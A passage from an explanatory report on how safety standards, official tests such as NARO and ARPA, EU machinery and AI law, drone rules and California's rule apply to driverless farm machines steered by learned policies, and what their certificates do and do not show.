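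False precision is easier to deal with, because the manufacturer can publish its result for several prior confidences instead of one, as in the table for 3,000 hours. If the decision to release the tractor depends on whether the prior is 50 or 90 per cent, the operating hours don't provide enough evidence to decide.

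## What standards, laws and certificates attest

A manufacturer writes its own safety case, so growers, insurers and inspectors often want confirmation from somebody else. This may be a test report, a certificate or a mark on the machine, and each refers to particular requirements in a law or technical standard. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the relevant standards but does not certify machines, so the manufacturer or a testing company decides whether a tractor complies.

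### Standards for farm and construction machines

The main standard for driverless farm machines is ISO 18497. Part 2 of the current edition, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers systems that keep the machine from hitting people and obstacles. Designers must prevent missed, late and wrong detections. Part 2 lists 18 common reasons why a system misses a person or detects one too late, including dust, direct sunlight, crops that hide the person and uneven ground that tilts a laser scanner towards the sky. It also lists reasons for misclassification. Of all the reasons in both lists, the one that comes closest to the problems of a learned policy is a model that cannot interpret real conditions because of its training or validation.

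ISO warns that there is "no sensing technology that works perfectly in all conditions", and that both manufacturer and operator need to know the limitations. Part 2 has an annex on detection performance, but it is informative, which means it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The standard excludes forestry and public roads, so it doesn't apply to the log crane, or to a tractor crossing a road between two orchards.

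Part 4 of ISO 18497 covers verification and validation. According to its contents list, the clause on validation principles takes up about a page, while example test procedures fill about 25 pages of an informative annex. ISO describes the series as general design principles from which committees can develop detailed standards for particular machines, so a manufacturer can follow ISO 18497 without running any particular test from the annex. Part 4 also excludes additional requirements for verification and validation from its scope. A statement that a tractor meets ISO 18497 is of little use to a grower unless it includes the tests and their results.

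ISO 25119 deals with a different danger, the failure of a safety-related control system. For example, the mowing tractor must still stop if the cable to its laser scanner breaks. Engineers rate how badly a failure could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger and how easily they could avoid harm. These ratings determine the required performance level, from "a" to "e". A higher level calls for more reliable parts, better fault detection and stricter software development. The third rating needs care on a driverless machine, because nobody is in the cab to notice a problem and brake.

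The manufacturer, or a testing company it hires, checks the design and the development records against the required level. This check provides good evidence about the wiring, the brake controller and the speed limiter, but weak evidence about a neural network, which can miss a person even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings, but only for road vehicles.

ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, including excavators. It addresses both the machine and its surroundings, including positioning, site maps, obstacle detection, radio links, supervision and control over who enters the working area. The standard is easier to apply in a mine, where a fence and a gate can keep people away from the machines, than on a building site where people work beside the excavator. It requires a risk assessment of the whole system, but an assessor can complete this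 assessment without measuring how often a learned policy digs in the wrong place.

### The Japanese tractor test

Japan has one of the few official tests with published pass criteria, the *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021) from the National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO). It applies to ride-on tractors that work with nobody aboard while an operator supervises from in or near the field. NARO runs the test and decides whether the tractor passes.

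In the main safety test, the tractor drives at its maximum permitted speed on a flat, paved surface towards a standard obstacle up to 38 centimetres across. Testers place the obstacle on the tractor's centre line and in line with each outer edge of the tractor and its implement, and test forwards and in reverse. When the obstacle enters an outer warning zone, the tractor must give a warning. When it enters the inner hazard zone, the tractor and implement must stop without touching the obstacle.

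The testers also break the radio link to the operator's control unit, and the tractor must then stop by itself. Finally, the tractor works a field of at least 50 by 20 metres with an implement the manufacturer chose. It must stay inside the set boundary and show no significant defects in operation or safety. In an optional test, the operator tells the parked tractor to start while the obstacle is in the hazard zone, and the tractor must not move.

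The published method does not specify how many times to repeat each test. If testers try each of the six positions in the hazard zone once and the tractor stops every time, the lower confidence bound on its stopping rate is only 61 per cent, and that figure applies only to the obstacle and surface tested. At 5 kilometres an hour, the mowing tractor would need about 0.8 metres to stop on dry pavement but 1.7 metres on a wet grass slope in an orchard. It could therefore pass the test on pavement with half a metre to spare and still hit the same obstacle in the orchard.

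The field run tests the learned policy only as part of the whole machine, and possibly in only one field. NARO doesn't examine the demonstrations or the network. This is reasonable for a minimum standard, and Japan Finance Corporation's *ロボット農機の安全性確保のための安全性検査の実施方法及び基準* (2019) describes the criteria as the least that such machines must satisfy given current technology.

### The French ARPA tests

The French national research institute INRAE developed the Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA) tests with robot manufacturers. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) compares these tests with the Japanese test.

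ARPA 1 resembles NARO's obstacle test and uses the ISO obstacle, which represents a seated person. The robot must raise an alarm and stop before hitting the obstacle, first when it is straight ahead and then when it is to the side. In ARPA 2, the robot stands still in a chamber that produces fog or rain, and testers check whether it detects the obstacle at the edges of its hazard and warning zones. They first run the test without the obstacle, which can reveal a sensor that mistakes fog for an object.

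ARPA 3 tests whether a robot stays in its working area. The area has an irregular, whale-like outline with sharp and wide corners, and its size depends on the robot's. In two of the three test modes, the robot follows assigned paths inside the area. In the third, testers give it a path that crosses the edge. This is a good way to test a geofence because testers don't have to wait for the policy to make a dangerous mistake.

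ARPA 4 is the most relevant to an orchard. Testers place a child dummy in a field or between orchard rows, heated so that thermal cameras can detect it. The dummy stands, or lies along or across the robot's path. The robot must stop before it or its implement touches the dummy. NARO uses one obstacle to represent both people and objects, so its test cannot show whether a tractor recognises someone lying down.

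The four tests still leave out important combinations of conditions. As Piovaccari and colleagues describe them, the fog and rain test uses a stationary robot and the seated-person obstacle, while the lying dummy appears in a different test. A tractor could pass both and still hit a person lying in tall grass when low sun, thick dust and a wet slope occur together. AgroTechnoPôle's *Test to evaluate agricultural technologies with integrated AI via AgrifoodTEF* describes the conditions as controlled and reproducible, which makes machines easier to compare but leaves out some of the variety found on farms.

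Manufacturers can buy the tests at INRAE's site in Montoldre. AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 1* takes about three days and uses a laser tracker to measure the robot's movement. *ARPA 4* takes about five days and uses mannequins placed in artificial crop rows. In both, the manufacturer can choose which safety features to evaluate and must have a representative present.

The report belongs exclusively to the customer who ordered the test, so a buyer may never learn of a failed test. A manufacturer could also make its sensors more sensitive during the test than a grower would tolerate in daily work. The buyer should ask for the full report and check that the machine on sale has the same settings.

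### Pass marks and the search for a common test

ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), a British test, sets numerical pass marks. A robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95 per cent of trials, react within half a second, keep at least 30 centimetres away, stop within 5 centimetres of the calculated point and have no collisions.

The pass mark applies to the detection rate in the trials, not the robot's true rate. A robot that makes 19 detections in 20 trials passes, but the lower confidence bound on its true rate is only 78 per cent. Even 95 detections in 100 trials would give a bound of about 90 per cent.

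No internationally recognised certificate exists for these machines yet. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run voluntary tractor tests since 1959, and participating countries recognise one another's results. INRAE's *Study of standards and procedures* describes work with the OECD on a draft protocol for autonomous vehicles, prompted by a lack of clear common rules. In December 2025, the OECD's *Tractor Codes Sub-Working Groups* (2025) still listed the feasibility of a common test code as a question to explore.

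*Agricultural Robots with Safety Issues* (Silleli, 2026) presents two parts of a draft method. One checks the geofence with the tractor at its maximum permitted speed, in a field large enough for at least ten turns. The other, much like NARO's optional test, places an obstacle in front of a halted tractor that is about to start. Agreement on these tests would save manufacturers from repeating them in every country. But ten turns without leaving the field give a lower bound of only 74 per cent on the success rate.

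### Which European law covers a tractor

A driverless tractor may come under either of two European laws. Under Regulation 167/2013, which covers agricultural and forestry vehicles, national authorities approve each type of tractor after tests of features such as brakes, steering and rollover protection. Most other farm machines still come under the Machinery Directive of 2006. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that neither law addresses autonomous vehicles.

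The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It introduces the term "autonomous mobile machinery" for machines that can travel and work without constant interaction with an operator. Such a machine must work in an enclosed area with protection around its edge, have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both.

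The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by the older Regulation 167/2013, but not the machinery mounted on them. The older law counts a vehicle as a tractor only if its maximum design speed is at least 6 kilometres an hour, so a purpose-built mowing robot that cannot exceed 5 would come under the Machinery Regulation. An ordinary small tractor automated by its manufacturer can drive faster, so it remains under tractor law even when its software limits it to 5 kilometres an hour in the orchard. The mower behind it comes under the Machinery Regulation. Two machines that do the same work with the same policy may therefore need different approvals.

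### When an outside assessor is compulsory

Under the Machinery Regulation, most manufacturers may assess their own machines. They compile technical documents, declare that the machine meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. For the categories in part A of Annex I, manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to carry out assessments. Part A includes safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

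An imitation-learned steering policy may meet neither of the two conditions in that wording. A safety function is a protective measure whose failure would increase a risk, such as stopping for a person. If the policy only steers and a conventional laser scanner triggers the brakes, the learned part probably does not ensure a safety function, although a steering mistake could still injure someone.

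It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that no longer changes after training, because the regulation does not define the term. The natural reading is that the behaviour must keep changing in use, and the risk assessment requirements refer to hazards from a machine's intended evolution after it goes on sale. On that reading, a network fixed after training is not self-evolving, even if the manufacturer replaces it every year.

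A broader reading that includes frozen networks is also defensible. The legislators required outside assessment partly because such systems are opaque and depend on data, and these problems are just as serious in a frozen network. Piovaccari and colleagues also place autonomous machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems in part A, without excluding frozen ones. The narrower reading fits the wording better, but a manufacturer whose network detects people would be wise to consult a notified body before relying on that reading.

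For a machine that comes under the regulation, the likely results are:

| Design | Is outside assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|
| A frozen policy steers, and a conventional scanner stops the machine | Probably not because of the learned policy |
| A frozen network detects people and stops the machine | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| A network that keeps learning in the field detects people and stops the machine | Yes |

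A scanner that detects people and is sold separately falls under part B of the annex. Its manufacturer may assess it without a notified body only if the manufacturer applies official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Where outside assessment is compulsory, one route is for a notified body to examine the documents and a sample machine, then certify that type. The manufacturer must report later changes that may affect whether the machine still complies, such as retraining its person detector. The notified body would examine that detector, but not necessarily the policy that steers the machine along the row.

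### Moving the AI rules into machinery law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery. Since the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force on 27 July 2026, only a few of the Act's provisions have applied to machinery, including the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The European Commission must add the remaining requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary law it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council.

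The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. The act must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reports. An assessor would then have to examine the demonstrations behind a high-risk system as well as the finished machine.

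Whether these rules apply to the mowing tractor depends partly on the definition of a "safety component". Under the amended AI Act, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for automation or convenience. A steering policy that could drive into a worker seems to meet that definition. However, a safety component is high-risk only if the product must also undergo outside assessment. The new requirements may therefore not apply to a frozen network if it is not "self-evolving".

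The main argument for the change is that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the machine that contains it (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The European Union also cites the specific nature of machinery and promises protection consistent with the AI Act. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the relevant safety requirements.

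The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection for two years. It says that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that standards cannot create protection that the law does not require. It also fears that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported emergency braking. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, records that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

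The two-year gap is less serious than it looks, because the same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products until 2 August 2028. Those requirements would not have protected machinery workers before then even if machinery had stayed under the Act. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements also apply from January 2027. The union's concern is stronger if the delegated act is late or incomplete, because machinery would then have weaker rules than other products from August 2028. Under the wording adopted in July, emergency braking still counts as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury.

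### Drones in Europe and the United States

European drone law mostly regulates flights according to their risk. In the "open" category, a pilot can fly a drone weighing less than 25 kilograms without prior authorisation if it stays in sight, below 120 metres and at the required distance from people. This category excludes autonomous flights, which the law defines as flights in which the pilot cannot intervene. Wei and colleagues tested a drone steered by a learned policy, with a pilot ready to take over. A similar flight in the open category would not count as autonomous, and nobody would have to assess the policy beforehand.

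Spraying, or flying out of sight, usually moves the drone into the "specific" category, where the operator normally needs authorisation from the national aviation authority. The usual method of assessing the risk is SORA, short for Specific Operations Risk Assessment:

1. The operator describes the flight and the drone.
2. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
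3. The operator rates the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft.
4. Together, these ratings give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the authority needs about the drone's design, the crew and the procedures.

At low levels, the operator can often just declare that it meets a requirement, but at high levels an independent party has to check the evidence.

A small drone flying slowly between trees in a closed orchard would probably receive a low level, because it is unlikely to hit a bystander or an aeroplane. SORA is designed to protect people not involved in the flight, so a drone that hits a branch in every row could still meet SORA's requirements if it always falls inside the orchard. The authorisation is therefore poor evidence of how well the policy steers.

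The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation only indirectly. The Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In 2026, the European Union extended that duty to more parts of aviation law but left existing aviation authorities and assessment procedures in place.

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the pilot, who normally has to keep the drone in sight and be able to direct its flight. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate. Spraying also requires an agricultural operator's certificate under Part 137. A pilot can therefore hold every necessary certificate even if the FAA has never examined the learned policy.

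Part 107 requires a waiver for flying a drone out of sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules for these flights, Part 108, which would have manufacturers declare that their drones meet accepted technical standards. The declarations would add evidence about the aircraft, but the rules still would not require a confidence bound on the share of orchard rows a drone completes.

### California's rule on driverless tractors

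California has no approval test for driverless tractors, but it restricts where they may work. A 1977 rule requires self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it is moving. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) reports that the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, relaxed its interpretation in August 2024. Driverless machines may now work in fields where no employees are present, because the agency does not consider such fields workplaces under its authority.

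This restriction suits an orchard sprayer made by GUSS. One person in a pickup at the edge of the field can supervise up to eight of these machines, and workers should stay away from the chemicals anyway. It does not help a grower who wants a driverless cart to carry fruit among pickers. The restriction is simple to enforce and does not depend on how a policy was trained. But it protects workers only if the field is empty, and someone who has collapsed in the grass may be hard to find.

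In late 2025, Cal/OSHA staff gave the state's standards board four options for driverless tractors, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. The board could allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people, require a safety driver or observer during testing, have the agency approve machines before commercial use, or leave the rule unchanged. The approval option would also require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.

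Farm groups and manufacturers objected that case-by-case approval would overwhelm the agency and delay machines that could keep workers away from pesticides and rollovers. A learned policy strengthens this objection, since the agency would have to decide whether each retrained version needs a new approval. Labour representatives and safety experts wanted better data and clearer safeguards first. The state's advisory committee had found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary ones. Mandatory reports would help, especially if they included the hours worked.

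The board's chair said in late 2025 that no decision would come soon. In May 2026, *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* showed that the tractor committee had last met in August 2025 and that its next step was undecided. The 1977 rule was still in force. Companies can ask for an exemption, called a variance, but Agri-Pulse reported that only the tractor maker Monarch had been through that process.

### What a buyer may read into a certificate

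Suppose the mowing tractor comes with an ISO 25119 certificate for its braking system, a clean ARPA 4 report and a CE mark. All three can be accurate and useful, but a grower could easily take them to mean more than they do:

| What the document supports | What the grower may conclude | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer developed the braking system to a required performance level | The tractor will recognise people reliably | Detection rates for people in different poses, crops and light |
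| The tractor stopped for a child dummy in the test runs | It will stop for a child in my orchard | Many more runs, on wet slopes and in tall grass, dust and low sun |
| The manufacturer declared that the machine meets EU requirements | An independent body has tested how it drives | The name of any notified body and the part it assessed |
| The manufacturer identified hazards and reduced the risks | Serious accidents are extremely rare | Operating hours and incident records |

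None of these documents gives the share of rows the tractor can mow without help. The grower needs results from field trials in similar orchards for that. The certificates are most useful for parts the policy cannot override, such as the braking system.

Before buying, the grower should ask for the operating domain, the software version, the number of test runs and the full list of failures. If the manufacturer has retrained the policy or changed the mower since those tests, the manufacturer should also show which tests it repeated.
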